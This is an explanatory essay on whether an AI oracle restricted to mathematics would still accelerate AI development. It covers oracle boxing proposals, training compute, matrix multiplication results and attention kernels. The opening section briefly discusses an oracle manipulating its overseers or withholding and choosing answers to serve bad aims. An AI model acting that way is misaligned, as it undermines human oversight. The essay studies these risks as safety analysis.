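# Whether a mathematics-only AI oracle would still speed up AI development

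## What a mathematics-only oracle is and where mathematics enters AI training

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It does not send messages, move money or run programs on other machines. People read its answers and decide what to do with them. The LessWrong entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the design at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and they worried that a system far above it would have great power to steer the future by goals its builders had got wrong. Restricting such a system to answering questions seemed one way to limit the damage. They considered physical isolation, the danger that the oracle would manipulate the people around it, and which questions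 are safe to ask. They concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

One response to the last of those worries is a mathematics-only oracle, which may answer only questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The closest published proposal is "STEM AI", from Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Hubinger proposed training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, while researchers use transparency tools (methods for reading a model's internal computation) to make sure that it is not thinking about anything else. This was meant to keep the model from learning about people, since a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour is much less able to deceive them. STEM AI covers more subjects than a mathematics-only oracle, including protein folding and nanotechnology, but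 it also limits what the model learns. The rule for a mathematics-only oracle limits only what people may ask, whatever the model happens to know.

There is a good case for restricting an oracle to abstract subjects. An answer about how a virus spreads, or which message will move a bloc of voters, can do harm as soon as somebody acts on it, while an answer about prime numbers has no obvious way to do so. Mathematical answers can also be checked in a way that answers about biology and politics can't. The person asking can demand a formal proof, written in a language strict enough for a small program, called a proof checker, to check each line. An oracle with bad aims could still withhold an answer or pick one valid proof over another, but it could not pass off a false theorem as true, provided that the checker works and the formal statement is the one the asker meant.

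The check establishes only that the theorem is true and doesn't restrict what anyone does with it afterwards. This is a particular problem for AI development because a language model is the result of a very long calculation, whereas making a pathogen takes a great deal of laboratory work beyond any theorem. Hubinger raised a similar concern about STEM AI, which might yield technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely that the systems would be aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. Whether this concern also applies to an AI limited to mathematics depends on how much of AI training is mathematics.

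### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, most of which are stored in rectangular tables called matrices. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data. This stage, called pretraining, repeats one short loop.

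1. The computer takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and runs it through the model. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next.
2. It then computes the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.
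3. Working backwards from the loss with the chain rule of calculus, it computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
4. The optimizer, a fixed rule, turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The simplest such rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from them.

The process then repeats with the next batch until the text or the budget runs out. Developers measure the result by pretraining loss, which is the loss on text the model has not seen. Lower is better. OpenAI has published this figure, under the name log-perplexity, for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, using a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen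 by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the optimizer shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This stage also uses weights, gradients and an optimizer, but a method that only improves text prediction does not improve it.

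Each operation in the loop runs as a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. *PipeWeave* (2026) breaks down the running time of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on four Nvidia A100 chips. Matrix multiplication takes the largest share, and the rest goes to attention (the step that relates tokens to one another), rescaling and other element-by-element operations, and communication between chips. Those measurements are for a finished model answering queries, but training uses the same matrix products and adds more of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains why designers have a reason to prefer models built around matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices the ordinary way takes on the order of *n*³ operations on only about *n*² numbers, so with larger matrices a chip does more arithmetic for each number it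 fetches, and fetching is often the bottleneck.

The dominance of matrix products also gives a simple rule for the cost of a run. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs two further products for every matrix, one to find how the loss depends on the weights and one to carry the calculation back to the layer before, which makes 4 more. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is therefore about

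6 × parameters × tokens.

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same rule with the same split. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters (a hundred billion) on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out part of the attention step, which needs more compute as the text the model processes at once gets longer. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, that part becomes dominant at around 64,000 tokens for a large model with a width of about 8,000.

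Dividing the number of operations by the hardware's speed gives the time they take. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip delivers 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 176,000 chip-days, so ten thousand chips would finish in about two and a half weeks. This much compute is no longer remarkable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

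### Measuring what an improvement is worth

An oracle's answer could affect almost any part of this process. It might be a way to multiply matrices with fewer operations, a better rule for the optimizer, or a theorem about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Researchers compare such different improvements by their efficiency gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. With a gain of 2, the run above needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁴. A developer can also keep the same compute budget and train a better model, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* multiplies the gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute".

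The gain can vary with the amount of compute used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of compute. If the old method with compute *C* and the new method with compute *C*/*g*(*C*) perform equally well, then *g*(*C*) is the gain at that scale. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, which transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A method whose gain grows with compute in this way is called a scale-dependent improvement. Such a method can change an exponent in the scaling laws, the fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data and compute, whereas most methods change only a constant. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary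 Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that researchers should report whether a new method improves the constant or the exponent, since a better constant gives the same gain at every scale, while the gain from a better exponent grows with compute.

The gains from different improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time and then combined them. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the experiment gave 7.9-fold. The combined gain from ten good oracle answers would probably also be much smaller than the product of their separate gains.

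Efficiency gain measures only the reduction in operations, but a developer can also save money by running the same operations faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* tried to separate these two sources of savings in the NanoGPT speedruns, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Nearly all the algorithmic progress there came from doing fewer operations. The balance could well be different for frontier training, where thousands of chips have to exchange data.

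When an answer speeds up only one part of the work, the rest of the work limits the benefit. Suppose that a part takes a share *f* of the total cost, and that it becomes *s* times faster. The new cost is what was left alone, 1 − *f*, plus the shrunken part, *f*/*s*. The whole therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

Some recent optimizers process each gradient matrix with a series of matrix multiplications called Newton–Schulz before they change the weights. In an example from *Dion3*, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 is fine-tuned (given a short further training) on 32 chips. The ordinary work on each batch takes 4.35 seconds by the paper's estimate and Newton–Schulz takes 0.90, so *f* is 17%. If a mathematician found a version of Newton–Schulz that was twice as fast, the run would be 1/(0.83 + 0.085), or about 1.09,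 times as fast. Even if the routine took no time at all, the run would be only 1.2 times as fast. Newton–Schulz runs once per batch whatever the batch contains, so with batches four times as large *f* drops to about 5%, and eliminating the routine's time would make the run only about 5% faster.

The formula can also be used to estimate *f* from a reported speedup. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for discovering algorithms, found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, the company's main language model. This made the kernel that performs the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so no improvement to that kernel alone could have saved much more than 5%. An answer that made every matrix multiplication faster could save much more, because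 *f* would then be most of the run.

### Five kinds of answer

How useful an answer is to an engineer depends heavily on its form. A small example is the problem of finding the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices. The schoolbook method uses eight, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that uses seven.

The simplest answer an oracle can give is yes or no. If an engineer asks whether seven multiplications are enough, a "yes" gives the engineer a reason to look for a method but doesn't supply one, while a "no" prevents a pointless search. A provability oracle gives only this kind of answer, because it reports only whether a given statement has a proof in a fixed formal system.

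Some proofs establish that a thing exists without producing it, for instance by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction. Such a proof gives an engineer little more than a trustworthy "yes" would. Other proofs are constructive and show how to build the thing, so the reader also gets a method. A rule that allows "only proofs" can therefore still let the oracle provide methods.

A witness is an explicit object whose existence proves a claim. Here the witness is Strassen's seven products and the way to combine them. Anyone can check it by multiplying out, and an engineer can quickly code it. A set of weights can also be a witness, for the claim that some model of a given size reaches a given loss.

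An algorithm, the form of result that engineers want most, is a procedure that works for a whole class of inputs. (Strictly, it is also a witness to the claim that a procedure with a certain number of steps exists.) Strassen's seven products become an algorithm when one cuts each large matrix into four blocks, treats each block as a single number, and repeats the method inside the blocks.

The last kind is new theory, meaning definitions and theorems that change how people see a problem. In matrix multiplication, mathematicians learned to restate the search for fewer multiplications as a search for short ways to write a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces. An engineer can't run this kind of theory, but it gives a better idea of where to search and when to stop. Its value depends on people, or other AI systems, being able to use it. It is also the hardest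 kind for outsiders to judge, because a proof checker can verify every theorem without showing whether any of them matters to AI.

### From an answer to a better model

Suppose the oracle has delivered something promising. Four steps lie between it and a better frontier model, and only the first is mathematics.

Somebody first has to derive an algorithm from the answer, if it is not one already, and that algorithm has to improve on existing ones at the sizes and numerical precision that real models use. A new method might be faster only on matrices larger than any chip will ever hold.

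An algorithm that needs fewer operations may not run faster once implemented, because operations take different amounts of time on a chip. Manufacturers build their hardware around ordinary matrix multiplication, and programmers have spent years tuning kernels for it. *PipeWeave* lists specialized kernels for 8-bit numbers and for models that send each token to only a few of their sub-networks. A new algorithm saves time only if it runs faster than these kernels, including the time it spends moving data to and from memory.

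The third step is to test on small models whether the method makes the trained model better, which mathematics alone seldom settles. Small tests can mislead. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 64 models from scratch to compare architectures. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical academic budget, differences between carefully tuned designs could nearly disappear. They became measurable at one to two trillion tokens. At that scale, adding the "Canon layer", which mixes information between neighbouring tokens, let an 8-billion-parameter model reach the same score on a standard knowledge test with about 30% fewer tokens. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, the academic run takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens needs about 60 times as much. An oracle could have proposed the Canon layer, but confirming that it was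 useful took a lot of chips.

The last step is the frontier run, in which a developer commits months and a large part of its hardware to one recipe. An untested idea can spoil the run, so the developer may well choose a modest but certain gain over a large uncertain one. Every step after the first needs engineers and compute, which AI companies have but a mathematics-only oracle does not supply.

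### Speeding up AI, and setting off a loop

Whether answers from a mathematics-only oracle would speed up AI development at all is a separate question from whether they are the most direct route to self-reinforcing gains, in which better AI finds better methods and those methods produce better AI. Even a small gain is enough for a yes to the first question, and a 1% saving on the training of Gemini already qualifies. The second question requires comparing abstract answers with better data, more chips, and AI systems that write code and run experiments. It also depends heavily on the returns parameter, which is the number of doublings of software efficiency that each doubling of research input produces.

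Whether AI can speed up AI development and how much a mathematics-only oracle could contribute are separate questions, and evidence on one is often poor evidence on the other. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That would show that AI can speed up AI development, but not how much of the work a mathematics-only oracle could have done.

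A speed-up can be real without causing further speed-ups. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability in proportion, but only up to a limit set by training compute. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute, capability is *A* × *T* while *A* is below *T*, and then stays at *T*² however much further the algorithms improve. In this model, an oracle could supply a decade's worth of ideas in a week, but most of them wouldn't raise capability until compute grew. The paper also offers another reading of the evidence behind the model. Researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. With compute held fixed, they might have looked for different ones.

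## Answers that make the same computation cheaper

Some answers would leave the model, its data and its training method unchanged and only speed up the arithmetic. Matrix multiplication is the obvious target because it takes more of the running time than anything else. Mathematicians have studied it for its own sake since the 1960s, so any rule that let an oracle do theoretical computer science would let it work on this problem.

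### Seven products instead of eight

Let *A* and *B* be 2-by-2 matrices and *C* their product. Every entry of *C* is a sum of two products, for instance *c*₁₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, and four such entries take eight multiplications. Strassen's method computes seven different products:

- *p*₁ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂)
- *p*₂ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂) *b*₁₁
- *p*₃ = *a*₁₁ (*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)
- *p*₄ = *a*₂₂ (*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁)
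- *p*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂) *b*₂₂
- *p*₆ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)
- *p*₇ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂)

The entries of *C* are then sums and differences of these:

- *c*₁₁ = *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇
- *c*₁₂ = *p*₃ + *p*₅
- *c*₂₁ = *p*₂ + *p*₄
- *c*₂₂ = *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₆

For example, *p*₃ + *p*₅ multiplies out to *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave *c*₁₂.

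The method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method needs 4, so it is a poor choice when the entries are single numbers. However, the formulas always keep the factor from *A* on the left and the factor from *B* on the right, so they still hold when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. The saved multiplication is then a whole matrix product, which takes a number of operations that grows as *n*³, while the extra additions grow only as *n*². Each time the method is repeated inside the blocks, 7/8 of the multiplications remain. A matrix with 16,384 (2¹⁴) rows and columns allows 14 levels, which leave (7/8)¹⁴ of the multiplications, or about 15%.

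### The search for better schemes

Finding a scheme like Strassen's is a problem in pure algebra. If the four entries of each matrix are numbered from 1 to 4, matrix multiplication can be described by a 4-by-4-by-4 array, called a tensor, with a 1 at position (*i*, *j*, *k*) if *aᵢbⱼ* is a term of *cₖ* and a 0 otherwise. One multiplication in a scheme takes a weighted sum of the *a*'s, with weights *u*, times a weighted sum of the *b*'s, with weights *v*, and adds the result to the outputs with weights *w*. This multiplication contributes *uᵢvⱼwₖ* at position (*i*, *j*, *k*). A scheme with *R* multiplications is therefore a way to write the tensor as a sum of *R* arrays of this form, and the smallest *R* is the rank of the tensor. For 2-by-2 matrices the rank is 7, since Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six multiplications are not enough.

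The search quickly gets harder as the matrices grow. For 4-by-4 matrices, the tensor has 4,096 positions, each of which gives an equation, and a scheme with 48 multiplications has 2,304 weights that must satisfy all of them. A computer can check a proposed scheme almost instantly, but nobody has an efficient general way to find one. An oracle would be most useful and easiest to trust on this kind of problem, because its answer would be a scheme that we could check directly.

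AI systems have already made progress on it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022. AlphaTensor treats the search as a game in which each move removes one simple array from the tensor, and the goal is to reach zero in as few moves as possible. A version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, plays the game. AlphaTensor beat the best known multiplication counts for several matrix sizes. For 4-by-4 matrices it found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but the scheme works only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is of no use for a model's weights.

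AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor, searches through programs instead. As *Strassen, minus one* explains, Google's Gemini model proposes changes to a piece of code, and an automatic checker keeps only schemes that compute the right product. AlphaEvolve found a scheme for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice and 64 for the schoolbook method. The scheme uses complex numbers as weights, so the chip has to multiply complex numbers even if the matrices are real. Each complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, which would wipe out the gain in a language model. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed this obstacle a month later with a 48-multiplication scheme that needs no complex numbers.

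A 4-by-4 scheme could run seven levels deep on matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. Using 48 multiplications at each level instead of 49 would save about 13% of the multiplications in Strassen's algorithm. If a chip's time depended only on the number of multiplications, that would be very good for AI developers.

### Strassen's method on a modern chip

Chips also have to move data, so a method with fewer operations can be slower. An Nvidia H100 moves about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to and from its main memory. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 2 × 16,384³ operations, about 8.8 trillion, or 8.9 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. One level of Strassen's method saves an eighth of that time, 1.1 milliseconds, but adds 18 additions on blocks of 134 megabytes each. Each addition reads two blocks and writes a third, so together they move about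 7.2 gigabytes, which takes 2.2 milliseconds. By this rough calculation, Strassen's method is about a millisecond slower overall.

A skilled programmer can recover some of this by merging the additions into the multiplication kernel, so the chip adds blocks together as it loads them. Larger matrices also help, because the saving grows faster than the data traffic. Without merging, the two are equal at about 32,000 rows and columns. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has a width of 8,192, so most of its matrices are well below that size in at least one dimension.

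In 2022 DeepMind also trained AlphaTensor by rewarding it for measured speed on a particular chip. The schemes it found multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual methods on an Nvidia V100 and on Google's TPU v2. Those chips can do less arithmetic per byte moved than newer ones, so reducing arithmetic saves more time on them. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per byte as a V100, and if this trend continues, methods that trade multiplications for additions will become harder to use.

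### The exponent

Theorists usually study a different quantity, the matrix multiplication exponent ω. It is the smallest number for which about *n*^ω operations are enough to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices as *n* grows, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent. Because the product has *n*² entries, ω is at least 2. The exponent is linked to rank, because a scheme that multiplies *m*-by-*m* matrices with *r* multiplications proves that ω is at most log *r* / log *m* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*). Strassen's scheme gives a bound of 2.807, and a 48-multiplication scheme gives 2.792.

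The definition of ω leaves out constant factors. A method that took 10¹⁰⁰ × *n*^2.3 operations would count as better than Strassen's, although no computer could finish running it. So theorists can have far better exponents than 2.79 while engineers still use the schoolbook method, whose exponent is 3.

For about forty years, every improvement to the bound on ω has come from the laser method. It starts with a tensor that takes unusually little computation, multiplies many copies of it together, and discards parts until what remains splits into separate matrix products. Recent versions treat the choice of what to discard as a numerical optimization problem, in which any valid solution proves a bound on ω. In 2025, Josh Alman and colleagues used this approach to reach 2.371339 with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*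 (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reformulated the problem to run on parallel hardware, which made it possible to use 7 million numbers. Gradient descent, the basic technique used to train language models, lowered the bound by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimization program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, October 6, 2026) used the problem's symmetries to reduce it to 212,820 numbers and lowered the bound slightly further.

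OpenAI beat Zadeh's record the same day, October 6, when it released a proof that ω is at most 9/4 (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). The last column of the table below shows how much each step reduces *n*^ω when *n* is 16,384.

| Date | Source | Bound on ω | Reduction in *n*^ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.16% |
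| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.37115924 | 0.017% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 69% |

In 1990, the bound on ω stood at 2.375477. All the records since then, up to Zadeh's, reduce *n*^ω by only about 4% at this size. François Le Gall, a computer scientist who held the record for several years, told Quanta Magazine for *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to obtain. OpenAI's result lowers the exponent by about 28 times as much as the earlier records since 1990 did together.

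This kind of answer is also the hardest to use. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October release, notes that the 13-page proof is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". By the end of the month, a human mathematician had supplied the missing algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) starts from the problem of multiplying one polynomial *A* by several others, *P*₁ to *P*_{c+1}, with fewer than *c* + 1 multiplications.

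1. Multiply *A* by each of the *c* differences *P*_j − *zP*_{j+1}, where *z* is the variable of the polynomials.
2. Shift each result by one more power of *z* than the last, and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels and leaves *AP*₁ − *z*^c *AP*_{c+1}. If *c* is large enough, the two remaining products don't overlap. One can read off *AP*₁ and then work out the others one after another.
3. This gives *c* + 1 products for *c* multiplications, but each difference is slightly longer than the polynomials it came from, which cancels the gain. The sum in step 2, however, has a gap of zeros between its two products. Pass, building on OpenAI's construction, fits part of one more product into that gap, which makes *c* + 2 outputs.

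Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain, and several further steps turn it into a scheme for matrices like Strassen's, only vastly larger. For a given *c*, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, already below every record from the laser method, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows. Pass still calls the algorithm "galactic", the usual word for methods with constants so large that they would save time only on astronomically large inputs.

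On November 24 OpenAI proved that the exponent can go no lower. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) states that any arithmetic circuit that multiplies *n*-by-*n* matrices needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Together with the October result, this makes ω exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster algorithm existed, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

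An engineer can do very little with this theorem. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, it proves that at least 1.5 billion multiplications are necessary, while the schoolbook method uses 4.4 trillion. It therefore doesn't rule out a nearly 3,000-fold saving, but it doesn't show whether any scheme for matrices of that size achieves even a hundredth of that. Maier expects no change in practical computing. The theorem has some value as guidance, since researchers can stop looking for exponents below 9/4, but no AI developer was spending money on that search.

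### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini

Google DeepMind reported a 1% cut in Gemini's training time, which came entirely from a better rule for dividing matrices into tiles. A chip can't fit two large matrices into its small, fast memory, so a kernel cuts them into rectangular tiles and works through those. The best tile shape depends on the shape of the matrices, and engineers write a rule to choose it. AlphaEvolve found a better rule by searching with half of the matrix shapes that occur in practice, and the researchers tested it on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster without changing the number of multiplications, so the gain had nothing to do with tensor rank.

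A 1% saving on the example run of 176,000 chip-days would free 1,760 chip-days. Google DeepMind reported that the work took days, where engineers would have needed months. AlphaEvolve also found a 32% speedup for an attention kernel and a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

Better kernels can speed up training only until it reaches the chip's peak speed. If training runs at 40% of that peak, as *Dion3* assumes, perfect kernels for the same operations would make it 2.5 times as fast. Any further speedup requires fewer operations, or less precise numbers that the chip can process faster.

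A mathematics-only oracle would also have had trouble finding this rule. AlphaEvolve scored its candidates by running them on real accelerators, while an oracle can only reason about a description of the chip. Few such descriptions fully capture how memory controllers, caches and compilers behave.

### Attention

In attention, each token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process one token, the model compares its query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every token it may look at, which gives a score *s*ⱼ for each. The output is the average of the values *v*ⱼ, with weights proportional to e^*s*ⱼ:

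output = Σ e^*s*ⱼ *v*ⱼ / Σ e^*s*ⱼ.

With *n* tokens, there are about *n*² scores. The obvious program computes them all, writes them to the chip's main memory, and then reads them back to take the average.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the whole table. It goes through the keys and values block by block and keeps only the largest score so far, *m*, and the two sums in the formula, with e^(*s*ⱼ − *m*) in place of e^*s*ⱼ. Subtracting *m* leaves the ratio unchanged and keeps the numbers from overflowing. When a later block contains a larger score, FlashAttention multiplies both sums by a correction factor. If the largest score rises from 2 to 5, for example, the factor is e^(2 − 5), about 0.05. The final ratio is the same as the obvious program's, apart from rounding.

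Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with standard attention on the forward and backward passes of a GPT-2 attention layer, using an Nvidia A100. FlashAttention did more arithmetic, 75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion, because it recomputes the attention scores in the backward pass instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Training GPT-2 was up to three times as fast as with a popular implementation. Training another model, BERT, was 15% faster than a well-tuned record, which is probably closer to what an already careful developer would have gained.

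The mathematics in FlashAttention is school algebra, and its value came from the choice of what to minimize. An oracle asked for the attention method with the least traffic between a large slow memory and a small fast one might well have returned FlashAttention, but one asked for the fewest operations would not have, because FlashAttention uses more operations than the obvious program. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better at reducing memory traffic for every size of fast memory.

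FlashAttention still computes all *n*² scores. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song studied whether a good approximation could avoid this. For vectors whose length grows like log *n*, they found a sharp threshold in the size of the numbers inside them. If the numbers stay well below √(log *n*), an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in time only slightly more than proportional to *n*. Once the numbers reach that size, no algorithm can do so in time *n*^(2 − ε) for any fixed ε above zero, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH is a conjecture about deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Under SETH, when the formula's clauses may be long enough, no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment.

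SETH turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI found an algorithm that solves these problems, for any fixed clause length, in 2 to the power of roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps. Alman and Song's lower bound depended on SETH, so it is now unsupported. As the blog notes, a consequence of SETH may still be true, so nobody now knows whether fast attention with large numbers is possible. The new algorithm doesn't help to build it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

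The new results on matrix multiplication apply to attention in much the same way. Computing attention scores means multiplying an *n*-by-*d* matrix of queries by a *d*-by-*n* matrix of keys. Amanov and colleagues show that when *d* is at most √*n*, this takes roughly *n*² operations, with an exponent that can be brought arbitrarily close to 2. With 16,384 tokens, √*n* is 128, which is the length of the query vectors in Llama 3. In theory, the saving approaches a factor of 128. But the result relies on the same kind of construction as the 9/4 bound, and there is no sign that the saving would appear at text lengths people actually use.

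### Storing numbers in fewer bits

When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 163,840 numbers per token in this key-value cache. At 16 bits each, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take up about 33 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip has to read the whole cache for every new token.

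Quantization stores each number in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few permitted levels. TurboQuant, a method that Amir Zandieh and colleagues at Google and elsewhere published in 2025, first rotates each vector in a random direction. The coordinates then follow a known bell-shaped distribution, whatever the original vector, so one fixed table of rounding levels works well for all of them. The method therefore also works on vectors with a few huge entries, which ordinary rounding handles badly. A second step uses one more bit per coordinate to encode the remaining error, so that the scores computed from the compressed keys are right on average.

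The paper shows that its method stores a vector of length 1, using *b* bits per coordinate, with an average squared error of at most about 2.7 × 4^(−*b*), and that no method can guarantee less than 4^(−*b*) for every vector. Each additional bit divides the error by 4, so the factor of 2.7 corresponds to log₄ 2.7, or about 0.7 bits. Even a perfect answer from an oracle could therefore save no more than about 0.7 bits per number at the same error. This limit applies to the worst possible vectors, so a method fitted to the keys and values that a particular model produces could beat it.

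In tests on long texts, TurboQuant matched the uncompressed cache at 3.5 bits per number and did slightly worse at 2.5. At 3.5 bits, the 33-gigabyte cache shrinks to about 7 gigabytes. Google later reported that computing attention scores on an H100 was up to eight times as fast with 4-bit keys as with 32-bit ones. Most systems already store keys in 16 bits or fewer, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

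### From cheaper answers to cheaper training

A better way to compress the key-value cache would help in training models as well as in using finished ones. Pretraining needs no cache, because the model processes all the tokens of a text at once. But in reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts at each task, using the cache, before the optimizer can update its weights.

In reinforcement learning, generating the attempts can take longer than training on them, even though generation needs only a third as much arithmetic per token. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, and at every step the chip must read all the weights and the cache from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. A smaller cache lets one chip work on more attempts at once and use each read of the weights for all of them. If generation takes 70% of the time in reinforcement learning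 and becomes twice as fast, the whole stage runs 1/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 1.5, times as fast. Generation's actual share of the time varies greatly with the length of the attempts, and it tends to be high for models that reason at length before they answer.

Compression can also make training unstable. The usual training rules assume that the attempts came from the model being updated, but a compressed model gives each token a slightly different probability, and the differences can add up over thousands of tokens. Developers can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, but the correction adds noise, which offsets some of the computation saved.

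Cheaper inference also helps AI development indirectly, because developers use existing models to write practice problems, filter training text and grade answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users can also move the chips it saves to training.

### Writing the costs into the question

Whether an answer of this kind matters to AI development depends mostly on the size of its constants and how well it fits the hardware. It must also tolerate rounding, which many schemes don't. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, about as many as a common 16-bit format, and let *a*₁₁ = 1, *a*₁₂ = 0, *b*₁₂ = 0.1 and *b*₂₂ = 1,000. The schoolbook formula correctly gives *c*₁₂ = 0.1. Strassen's method first computes *b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂ = −999.9, which the chip rounds to −1,000. It then adds *p*₃ = −1,000 and *p*₅ = 1,000 and gets 0. The problem is worse with 8-bit numbers, which developers now also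 use for training, and each further level of the method adds to the error.

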